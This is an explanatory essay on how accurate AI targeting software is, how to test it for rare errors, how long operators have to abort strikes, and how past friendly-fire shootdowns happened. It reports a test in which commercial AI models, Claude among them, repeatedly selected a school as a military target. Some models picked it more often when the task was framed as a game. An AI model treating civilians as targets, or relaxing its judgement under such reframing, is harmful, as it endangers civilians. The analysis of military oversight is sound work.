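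The law requires an attacker to be reasonably certain that a target is legitimate, according to *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog. A flag that is wrong half the time cannot provide that certainty by itself.

### Published figures from tests and the field

The best-known comparison between military software and people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' account of the data, Maven, the American system that picks out objects in drone and satellite images, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Engineers have since retrained the models, so these figures don't establish how well Maven works today.

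The published figures also omit how often Maven or an analyst mistakes a civilian object for a military one, which is half of what a reviewer needs. The comparison between them depends mostly on these two error rates. If both wrongly flagged 5 per cent of civilian vehicles in the munition's search box, 61 per cent of Maven's flags and 53 per cent of the analysts' would be wrong. But if the analysts wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent, about 10 per cent of their flags would be wrong.

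*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect during its early use in Somalia, which began in 2017. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), adds that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, the munition's 25-square-kilometre box would contain 250 incorrect detections. This is only a rough warning, because Maven looks for many kinds of objects in other kinds of images, and people sort through what it finds.

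*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the experimental Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time in 2021 failed after its sensor and viewing angle changed. The program first performed well in ideal conditions, using data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The figure of a quarter is a general's spoken estimate, given without a number of images, so it is good evidence that accuracy collapsed, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

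Figures from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. According to a 2025 essay on The Republic of Agora, the US Department of Defense did not appear to be developing the tools it needed to systematically assess, much less predict, the accuracy of military AI. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the American drones she investigated. Developers had given Maven's algorithms a huge amount of data on Chinese ships, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The US Army has since tested its own target-recognition software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona, but ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* gives no error rate for the software.

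The most detailed recent counts come from an experiment with commercial AI models not designed for weapons. Vals, a company that evaluates such models, showed them satellite images, some from as recently as 2025, of an area in southern Iran that included the school in Minab. It asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school in 22 of the 32 trials and OpenAI's models in none, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The experiment left out legal checks and human review, and the researchers had no access to some versions tailored for government. The results weaken Albergotti's suggestion that AI would have been unlikely to mistake the school for a base, although his argument assumed an internet search and Vals tested how the models read images.

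### Testing for rare errors

To show that the munition's false-flag rate is below 0.25 per cent, testers could present it with many civilian vehicles and count how many it flags. If it flags none, the rate could still be above zero, because a munition with a small error rate will often make no errors in a test.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Testers usually look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

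(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This value is the upper 95 per cent bound. After 30 clean trials, the error rate could still be about 10 per cent, and after 300 it could be 1 per cent. To support a rate below 0.25 per cent, the munition would have to assess about 1,200 civilian vehicles without wrongly flagging any as a target. If it made one error, the bound would rise to roughly 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and testers would need about 1,900 vehicles to support the same rate.

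Public demonstrations are much smaller than this. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in January 2026 a drone on a snow-covered Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, with a pilot on standby. A single success shows that the software can do the task, but statistically it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

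*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a larger trial, run by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed technology cluster. Drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed and were recommended for procurement. A drone that hits its target only half the time would pass such a test half the time, and even three hits out of three would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. (This figure comes from the full equation because the 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few trials.) The published scenario also includes no civilian vehicles, so a drone that would have attacked a passing bus as readily as the target could still have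 passed.

A large number of trials can be misleading too. If testers take 1,200 frames from one video of one lorry, they have still tested only one lorry, because the classifier will tend to make the same mistake in every frame. The Vals experiment has this limitation. OpenAI's models selected the school in none of 32 trials, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 9 per cent, but all the trials concerned the same school. When the researchers told the models that the task was a game, three OpenAI models selected the school 9, 11 and 13 times out of 32, or between 28 and 41 per cent. The bound from a test with no errors applies only to conditions like those in the test, and here it no longer held once the instructions changed.

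An average error rate can also hide a group of objects that the software nearly always gets wrong. Suppose 10 of the 190 civilian vehicles are lorries carrying pipes, and the munition flags eight of them. It flags an average of 1.5 of the other 180, so the overall false-flag rate is still 5 per cent. In the irrigation season, 40 of the 190 might be pipe lorries, and the munition would then flag about 33 civilian vehicles instead of 9.5. The share of wrong flags would rise from 51 to 79 per cent, with the same software and the same amount of traffic. Testers therefore need to examine likely lookalikes separately. If a random sample of 1,200 civilian vehicles contains only 36 pipe lorries and the munition flags none of the 1,200, the bound is 0.25 per cent for civilian vehicles overall but about 8 per cent for pipe lorries.

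This is why an accuracy target copied from another weapon has little value. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* similarly says there is no standard number for acceptable accuracy, because it depends on the training and test data, the design and the difficulty of the task. The article on the Air Force program adds that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, so researchers increasingly train software on artificial images. This shortage makes it hard to measure how well a weapon recognises launchers. It is a much weaker reason for not measuring how often the weapon mistakes other things for launchers, because ordinary vehicles such as farm lorries are easy to film.

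Software updates also make the error rate harder to estimate. Manson says that in the first months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American staff gathered new satellite images and had algorithms retrained overnight. This was probably sensible, because the old algorithms performed poorly with snow and tanks. But each retrained model can make new mistakes, so 1,200 trials of one version without an error do not establish the error rate of the next. A unit could run every new version on a fixed set of difficult test images before using it. If engineers repeatedly adjust the model until it passes, however, those images effectively become training data, and the unit needs new ones.

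The mathematics also assumes that objects appear on the battlefield in roughly the same proportions as in the test. An enemy who discovers that the munition mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers has a reason to put more such lorries in its path. Ordinary trials cannot bound the error rate under such deception, however many are run, so testers also need people who try to cause errors on purpose.

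### The case that autonomy reduces wrong strikes

A false-flag rate of 1 per cent might be terrible or a great improvement, depending on what the army would otherwise do. People also strike the wrong targets. Lawfare, an American website on national-security law, lists a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there on misidentified people that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

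Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. He replies that psychological research contradicts this ideal, because biases, exhaustion, stress and anger distort people's decisions, especially in combat. He expects improvements in sensors and software to make autonomous weapons better than soldiers at complying with the law of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued, similarly, that a frightened soldier may shoot first at someone who might be armed, whereas an army can program a robot to wait, because nobody dies if the robot is destroyed.

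This argument is strongest for soldiers in danger themselves, such as those at a checkpoint as a car approaches. It is weaker for the invented munition's operator, who sits several kilometres away and is in no danger from the lorry on the screen. Fatigue and boredom still affect that operator, but fear matters less. Heller's psychological evidence is good support for the claim that people err, but it doesn't include an error rate for any weapon. His conclusion that machines will do better is a forecast.

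Software can also notice things faster than people. In one case in Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst spotted a shepherd who had been in view for 40 seconds. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. But this is only one video, and the review that retells the case does not give the number of false detections in it. In Afghanistan in 2018 the software had identified trees as people, and an operator who constantly gets false warnings may not react to a correct one.

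The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes systems that look for civilians entering an area or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack when they detect a risk. It says AI could plausibly reduce misidentification. Because these warning systems add reasons not to attack, their errors mostly make the army miss legitimate strikes. They are therefore easier to justify than software that adds reasons to attack, even if both have the same error rate.

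Supporters also point to better guidance in the last seconds of an attack. The Ukrainian defence ministry reports that the number of hits from AI-guided strikes has risen tenfold since the start of 2026. Without knowing the number of attempts, we can't tell whether this reflects better guidance or many more drones. Even if guidance has improved, it can reduce only misses, not cases where the weapon misidentifies its target.

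### The replies

The main reply to Heller is that software misses context a person might use. The munition's software can't distinguish soldiers from farmers when men are loading tubes on to a lorry. A person might know that the irrigation season has begun, see children in the cab, or wonder why a launcher would be parked at a market. Heller answers that the law requires this kind of understanding far less often than critics assume, and that people are bad at it when it is required. His answer is convincing for a warship on the open sea, where identifying the object is nearly enough to decide whether it may be attacked. It is weaker for a lorry in a village, where context may be the only evidence that distinguishes a target from a civilian object.

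But people can also misread context. If the planners of a strike have seen everyone in the picture and misjudged who they are, software that detects people quickly will not correct the mistake. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed the 2021 Afghan strike, in which Maven played no part, on delays in putting AI on military drones, and believed the ten civilians would otherwise have survived. That is possible, but the software would have had to recognise that those people were harmless, which is harder than detecting them.

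The next reply is about untested conditions. A person who has never seen a combine harvester will probably recognise that it is unfamiliar, whereas a classifier with no "none of these" option may label it a launcher. ARI argues that neither the software nor its operators can reliably spot such errors as they happen, and adds that autonomy is most useful when the radio link has failed and nobody can correct the weapon. This reply would be much weaker if developers could make classifiers reliably recognise when an object is unfamiliar, which testers can check by including many objects that the developers never used.

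Finally, a person can have doubts at the moment of attack. An operator with a bad feeling about a lorry can wait, look from another angle or call someone. The munition applies whatever threshold its crew set before launch. Designers can program a second look or a pause, but they have to decide in advance what should trigger it. Still, people's doubts are unreliable, and people under pressure may not act on them. "The machine can't be worse than a human", another Maven team member told Manson, thinking of a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011. In the Pentagon's own figures, Maven scored 60 per cent and analysts 84 per cent, so the machine was worse, at least in that version and on that task.

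Software with a lower error rate than people could still cause more wrong strikes if it lets an army strike more often. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes with a 4 per cent error rate, then adopts software that halves the rate and lets it carry out 3,000 strikes. Wrong strikes rise from 40 to 60. Kraus cites the increase in strikes as one reason the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear. The comparison should use the error rate if the additional strikes would have happened anyway by other means, and the total number of wrong strikes if they would not.

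The comparison depends on the realistic alternative to the munition, which might be a drone whose operator approves each attack, an artillery barrage on the same farmland, or no attack at all. The munition could easily be safer than the barrage and more dangerous than the drone. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, suggests examining particular applications when asking whether military AI is inherently indiscriminate. This is a better approach than asking whether machines or people are more accurate in general.

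### Data that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a trial in which trained operators and the software judge the same recorded approaches. The recordings should contain civilian vehicles in the proportions expected in the field, along with lookalikes and unfamiliar objects. The operators should work full shifts and see video of the quality they would have in the field, so that the software is compared with people working under realistic conditions.

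A trial comparing the software's error rate with that of human operators would have to be large. Suppose the operators wrongly attack 1 per cent of civilian vehicles and the software 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need a separate sample of about 4,700 civilian vehicles for each. Testing both on the same vehicles could reduce the number.

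The trial must report both how often launchers are missed and how often civilian vehicles are wrongly flagged. In the original search box, software that recognises 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles would flag 9 launchers and 9.5 civilian vehicles. A cautious operator who recognises 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent would flag 6 launchers and about one civilian vehicle. The operator is far safer for the farmers but leaves three more launchers in action, which may be used to kill people elsewhere. Both error rates are needed to see this trade-off, though they don't determine how to weigh the deaths on each side.

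A third group in the trial should use the software as an adviser. ARI calls Maven the clearest available example of automated recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors in a supporting role, but gives no measured error rates for this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for an automated check of target lists against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check might have flagged the Minab school for human review. If people and software make different mistakes, the two together could do better than either alone, but only if people don't simply accept what the software proposes.

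Records from real operations would be needed to confirm the results, and current records are inadequate. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. A comparison requires a record of every strike, including the successful ones, with the software version, the operating mode and the person's role. Lists of mistakes alone can't give an error rate because they leave out the total number of strikes.

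Someone also has to find out what each strike hit. If the only record is the munition's own video and classification, the burnt-out pipe lorry will enter the database as a destroyed rocket launcher. It will count as a correct strike in calculating the weapon's error rate, and perhaps as a correctly labelled example in the training data for the next version.

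## Finding the last moment at which a strike can be stopped

The invented munition takes thirty seconds to fly the last 900 metres to the pipe lorry, but the operator can't use all of that time. The video reaches the screen late, the abort command takes time to travel back, and in the last few seconds the munition is too close to turn away. The time left over is the stopping window. If even an alert operator needs longer than that to notice the error and press the button, the strike will go ahead.

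### Drawing the timeline

The easiest way to draw the timeline of an attack is to start at impact and work backwards. Suppose the army replaces the munition with a faster model, which locks on to a vehicle from 1,000 metres and closes on it at 50 metres a second, so impact comes 20 seconds after lock-on. In the last 3 seconds, no command can turn the munition far enough to spare the lorry. A command takes 1 second to arrive, so the operator has to press the button at least 4 seconds before impact. The video also takes 1 second to arrive, so the operator sees the munition turn towards the lorry a second late.

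| Seconds after lock-on | Distance left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 m | The munition turns towards the lorry |
| 1 | 950 m | The turn appears on the operator's screen |
| 13 | 350 m | An operator who needs 12 seconds presses the button |
| 14 | 300 m | The command arrives and the munition breaks off |
| 16 | 200 m | Last moment at which pressing the button would work |
| 17 | 150 m | Last moment at which the munition can turn away |
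| 20 | 0 m | Impact, if nobody has stopped it |

The calculation behind the table is

stopping window = D / v − c − s

where D is the distance at lock-on, v is the closing speed, c is the final period in which the weapon cannot turn away, and s is the signal delay in both directions added together. For the faster munition, 1,000 divided by 50 is 20 seconds. Subtracting 3 seconds and then 2 leaves a window of 15 seconds, so an operator who needs 12 has 3 to spare.

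If the munition locks on from 500 metres instead, impact comes after 10 seconds and the window shrinks to 5 seconds. The same operator would press the button 13 seconds after lock-on, 3 seconds after the warhead has exploded. The button works, and the maker can truthfully list it in the specification, but the operator cannot press it in time to stop the strike.

The formula also gives a minimum lock-on distance. If a person needs h seconds, D must be at least v × (h + c + s). The minimum is 50 × 17, or 850 metres, for the faster munition and 510 metres for the original one. A buyer could write such a distance into a contract, which would be more useful than a requirement for "human supervision".

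Brochure figures for any of these inputs can mislead a reviewer. The closing speed includes the target's own movement. If the lorry is driving towards the faster munition at 20 metres a second, they close at 70 metres a second, and the window falls from 15 seconds to about 9. An operator who needs 12 seconds would then be too late. A weak or jammed link can also lengthen the signal delay.

The final period, c, depends on how sharply the munition can turn. An object that accelerates sideways at a metres per second squared moves ½ × a × t² metres off its path in t seconds. At 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of gravity, the munition would shift by 45 metres in 3 seconds but by only 5 metres in 1 second. If its warhead is dangerous out to 30 metres, the munition would need about 2.4 seconds to clear the lorry, so the 3 seconds in the example include a small margin. If there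 is a farmhouse 45 metres to the side, a late abort might move the explosion from the lorry to the house.

The starting point is usually the most doubtful input. The window opens when a person could first see the error, which may be well after lock-on. The original munition's 900-metre approach appears to give the operator 25 seconds. But if the pipes look like launch tubes on the operator's screen until the munition is 510 metres away, the calculation should use 510 metres, which gives a window of 12 seconds with no time to spare. A tracking error can open the window even later. If the faster munition has been following a real launcher and its tracker jumps to the lorry at 300 metres, the operator has 1 second.

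Some weapons give a person more time than the formula suggests. If the munition displays candidate vehicles while it is still searching, the operator can object before it turns towards any of them. The extra time counts only if the display identifies the particular vehicle, because an operator can't object to an attack on the lorry before knowing that the lorry is a candidate.

### When the last moment comes for different weapons

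Some weapons can be stopped until seconds before impact, while others can be stopped only before they find a target. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Weapon | Last moment for a stop | Time from then to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gun round fired at a target 1 km away | Firing | About 1 second |
| Missile without a command link, one-minute flight | Launch | 60 seconds |
| Missile with a command link, one-minute flight | Shortly before impact | About 5 seconds |
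| Loitering munition that can break off its dive | Shortly before impact | 4 seconds |
| Drone with no receiver | Launch | Up to 40 minutes |

The right-hand column shows the period in which the scene can change but nobody can react. A lorry at 10 metres a second covers 40 metres in 4 seconds and 24 kilometres in 40 minutes.

Nobody can call back a gun round, so the chance to stop it ends when the gun fires. Suppose an automatic gun on a ship classifies an aircraft approaching at 300 metres a second as a missile when it is 5 kilometres away, and opens fire at 2 kilometres. The crew has 10 seconds to intervene, less any delay in the display and the controls. An operator who needs 12 seconds would be too late to prevent the first rounds, though an order to cease fire could still cut the burst short.

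A missile without a command link also cannot be stopped after launch. Many such missiles are "fire-and-forget" weapons, which home in unaided on a target that a person has chosen. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American defence think tank CNAS, gives the heat-seeking AIM-9 air-to-air missile as an example. The person who launches an AIM-9 can check the particular target beforehand. That is harder with the CBU-105, an air-dropped weapon that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It flies to a group of targets and releases 40 small munitions, each of which selects an armoured vehicle for itself. The crew can protect a particular vehicle only before the munitions are released, when nobody knows which munition will attack which vehicle.

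A command link moves the last moment closer to impact. The launching crew may be able to order the missile to destroy itself or turn aside. If the missile depends on the launcher for guidance, the crew can also cut off that guidance, which will probably make the missile miss. Neither method works if the missile arrives before the crew recognises the mistake.

A drone that searches for its own targets but has no receiver has no stopping window, because the last moment to stop it comes before the error occurs. The American military developed such a weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), after the 1991 Gulf War. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers, more than six times the area of the invented munition's search box. According to CNAS, LOCAAS passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended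 attacks was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. A data link could have let people intervene, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and created new vulnerabilities.

A weapon can pose little danger to civilians even if nobody can stop its strikes. CAPTOR, an American mine that entered service in 1979, lay anchored in deep water and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Nobody oversaw it after activation. CNAS rates its risk of unintended attack as extremely low because it didn't target surface ships, there were no civilian objects at its depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Its safety therefore depended on what could be near it, and a drone searching farmland has no comparable protection against unintended attacks.

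In an air-defence system, an operator who takes back control prevents further launches but may not stop a missile already in the air. Patriot and Aegis can return quickly from automatic operation to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are flying in the defended airspace. A reviewer should ask the maker how long it takes to prevent another launch and how long it takes to make a missile in flight miss.

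Operators also need to know which of their actions can't be undone. ARI describes a second Patriot friendly-fire shootdown in the 2003 Iraq war. After a battery shot down the British jet, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that an attack would require a deliberate human step. In the second incident, the officer directing the engagement ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the order automatically triggered an attack. He either didn't know that it would or forgot under pressure. A timeline for that crew would put the last moment to stop the strike just before the "ready" order, but the officer apparently expected another decision to follow.

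### How long a person needs

The 12 seconds in the example might consist of 2 seconds to look at the right part of the screen, 5 to identify the vehicle again, 4 to decide and 1 to press the button. Judging a real weapon requires measured times, but the available figures cover only part of this sequence.

ARI reports that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving up to about 7 seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. For these figures, ARI cites a 2017 laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them, and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe in combat.

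The driving comparison is useful because a driver who has stopped paying attention, like the munition's operator, has to look up, work out what is happening and act in time. But the driver sees familiar objects at close range, while the operator sees a small, delayed picture labelled "rocket launcher" and has to work out that the label is wrong. That will probably take longer, so 7 seconds is better treated as a low estimate of the time needed to understand the scene. Stopping the strike takes further time, because the operator must still decide and act.

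On these figures, the 5-second window from 500 metres looks very poor. Operators would have passed the 3-second minimum, but they would still be working out what they were seeing when they had to press the button. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for a human decision has the same weakness, and ARI presents it as the lower limit of what is possible. The 15-second window is more plausible because it allows 7 seconds to understand the scene and 8 to decide and act, provided the operator is already looking at the right screen.

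Air defence can leave still less time. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact in the Patriot shootdown of the British jet. It argues that with so little time, manual and automatic mode are no different in practice. That may go slightly too far, because in manual mode the missile launches only if the operator acts. But ARI is right that the operator would have had little chance to examine the evidence in either mode.

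Judging a window requires the spread of response times as well as the average, because operators differ and the same operator is slower on some days. Suppose response times average 12 seconds and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. About 77 per cent of operators who object would do so within 15 seconds, but about 4 per cent would within 5. These shares are the timing factor, P(T | O), in the formula for the chance of a stop. With the other illustrative rates unchanged, operators would stop about 40 per cent of wrong attacks when the faster munition locks on from 1,000 metres, and about 2 per cent when it locks on from 500.

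The earlier example assumed that half of all objections come in time. This would be true of the original munition if its operator could first recognise the lorry from 510 metres, because the 12-second window would then equal the average response time. In real tests, a few people often take far longer than the rest, so testers should record every response time and count how many exceed the window.

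### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second Super Hornet. The case is useful evidence about timing because the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, reconstructed what people knew during the attack and when they acted. It is not evidence of how often software chooses a wrong target, because the ship's captain decided to fire.

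The cruiser's crew had a poor picture of the sky that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours in the evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that as the jets flew back, the team in the ship's combat information centre, which runs its defences, was changing shift. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage. The friend-or-foe equipment malfunctioned, as did the radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The new shift didn't know about the friend-or-foe fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) adds that investigators also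 blamed the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology, a sign of automation bias.

Air Force Times places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC, which would be 2:25 to 2:26 a.m. in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* instead gives a time shortly before 2 a.m., but the order of events is the same in both accounts.

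The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed that the ship was shooting at a drone. They realized they were the target only when the missile changed course towards them. An unnamed source in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* said they ejected about 3 seconds before it hit. The crew misread the launch even though they were trained aviators with a clear view and every reason to pay attention. An operator's response time likewise matters only once the screen shows something to respond to.

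The other jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then another missile leaving the cruiser and turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and delayed ejecting for "one more second", according to The War Zone. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before falling into the sea.

The strike group's lawyer noticed the error almost immediately, at 11:25, on seeing the symbols for friendly aircraft on a track that others had taken for an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." But according to the investigation's findings in Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of it. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went out at some point,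 but people ignored or didn't hear them. Neither account gives the time when the cruiser's own team realised what it had done.

The best opportunity to save the first jet came before the launch. The investigation concluded that sailors on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). After the launch, the crew had much less time. If the jet was 15 kilometres away and the missile averaged 750 metres a second (both figures are illustrative), they had 20 seconds to recognise the jet, agree that it was friendly and disrupt the missile's guidance. Disrupting the guidance was physically possible because the weapon was an SM-2, and most versions of that missile home in on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target. The published accounts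 don't report that the crew tried this for the first jet.

There was more time to protect the second jet, because for roughly a minute somebody only had to prevent another launch. The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the cruiser from firing again. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

It is still unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile in flight. In December 2024 Fox News reported that the Navy was investigating whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. A year later The Washington Times wrote that the missile had "deactivated before impact", but didn't say how, or whether a person had done it. The aircrew's account would also fit a missile that ran short of speed while chasing an accelerating jet. The burnt-out motor doesn't show which happened, because such missiles normally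 coast for part of their flight. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions only a "near miss". The second jet's survival is therefore not good evidence that a crew can stop a missile after launch.

The two launches were a minute apart, five times as long as the munition's operator needs in the example, but nobody prevented the second. In the example, one person watches the screen, decides whether to abort and presses the button. In the strike group, the people who noticed the error had to convince others who could give the order, over busy radio circuits, and the order then had to reach the people at the weapon controls. The time a person needs, h, should include all of these steps. If the munition's operator has to ask a commander before aborting, and the exchange takes 10 seconds, h rises from 12 seconds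 to 22. The original munition's 25-second window would still leave 3 seconds to spare, but the faster munition would hit the lorry before the operator had permission to stop it.

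## Judging whether the person supervising would catch the error

The calculation for the invented munition assumed that its operator would object to 60 per cent of wrong attacks. The chance of stopping a wrong attack depends on that figure alone in approval mode, and on three other factors as well in veto mode. The figure is easy to overestimate, because a reviewer who already knows that the picture shows a pipe lorry will find it hard to see anything else.

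To object, the operator has to be able to tell from the screen that the vehicle is a lorry, and then has to hold to that view while the software says "rocket launcher, 0.91". If S stands for seeing the error unaided and H for holding to that judgement, then

P(O) = P(S) × P(H | S)

If an operator would recognise the lorry unaided 80 per cent of the time, and sticks to that judgement against the software in 75 per cent of those cases, the operator objects to 60 per cent of wrong attacks. This calculation leaves out objections made by luck. A sharper camera makes the operator more likely to recognise the lorry, but may not make them more likely to stick to that judgement when the software disagrees.

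### Why people with time to object let an attack go on

Automation bias mostly affects the second number, though it can also stop people from looking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, draw on earlier research in which people use a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of searching for evidence. An operator who has watched the munition label forty vehicles correctly has learned that checking turns up nothing, and so only glances at the forty-first. Horowitz and Kahn also describe the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for relying on it.

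Deferring to the software is reasonable when the picture is too blurred to identify the target and the software has been right nineteen times in twenty. It becomes a bias when the picture clears and plainly shows pipes, but the operator still accepts the software's identification.

Supervising also erodes the knowledge a person needs to object. Someone flying a drone by hand knows which road it followed and which farm it just passed, because steering requires it. A supervisor has to work this out from scratch when something looks odd. Specialists call this knowledge situation awareness: a grasp of what is nearby, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot air-defence system, quotes a general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."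 He says that operators whose tasks a machine has taken over are slower to notice an abnormal event and to take back control.

Too much work harms supervision just as too little does. Suppose one operator supervises six munitions, each of which makes a thirty-second attack at a random moment in a forty-minute search. About one attack in eight will overlap with another, and during the overlap the operator can watch only one of them. Real attacks would cluster far more, because a convoy driving into the area would set off several munitions at once. ARI argues more generally that human oversight gets worse under the same speed and volume that make autonomy attractive to an army.

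Whether the operator catches the error also depends on what the screen shows. If it shows only a red box marked "rocket launcher" on a map, the operator has nothing to check the label against. Adding a confidence score doesn't help much, since it comes from the same software that made the mistake. To judge the target independently, the operator needs separate evidence, such as the raw video, a view from another angle or a report from someone who drove past that morning.

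Finally, hesitating can have consequences for the person supervising that attacking the wrong target does not. A crew that believes a missile is heading for it may die if it waits. The munition's operator is not in that danger, but may still have to explain an aborted attack to a commander who never asks about the attacks that went ahead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All these pressures were present when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The British case is better documented. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

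Late on 22 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system sorted the objects it tracked by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered a friend-or-foe query. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world. A jet descending towards the battery fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

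The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The crew fired because the symbol, the course and the lack of a reply were all consistent with an incoming missile.

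According to the board, which had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators, the crew had about one minute to decide. The figure sometimes given for this shootdown is ten seconds or less, which would have left them almost no time to stop the firing. In a minute they had time to object, but they saw no reason to. The board added that if they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

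Any doubt would have had to come from outside the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning cut off from headquarters.) The board considered that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

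The board identified many contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, the friend-or-foe failures at both ends, and the routes planners had given to returning aircraft. It also named the crews' training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The American inquiry was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had fired within existing procedures. Both inquiries agree that the crew followed procedures, so an inspector checking the battery's compliance that afternoon would have passed them.

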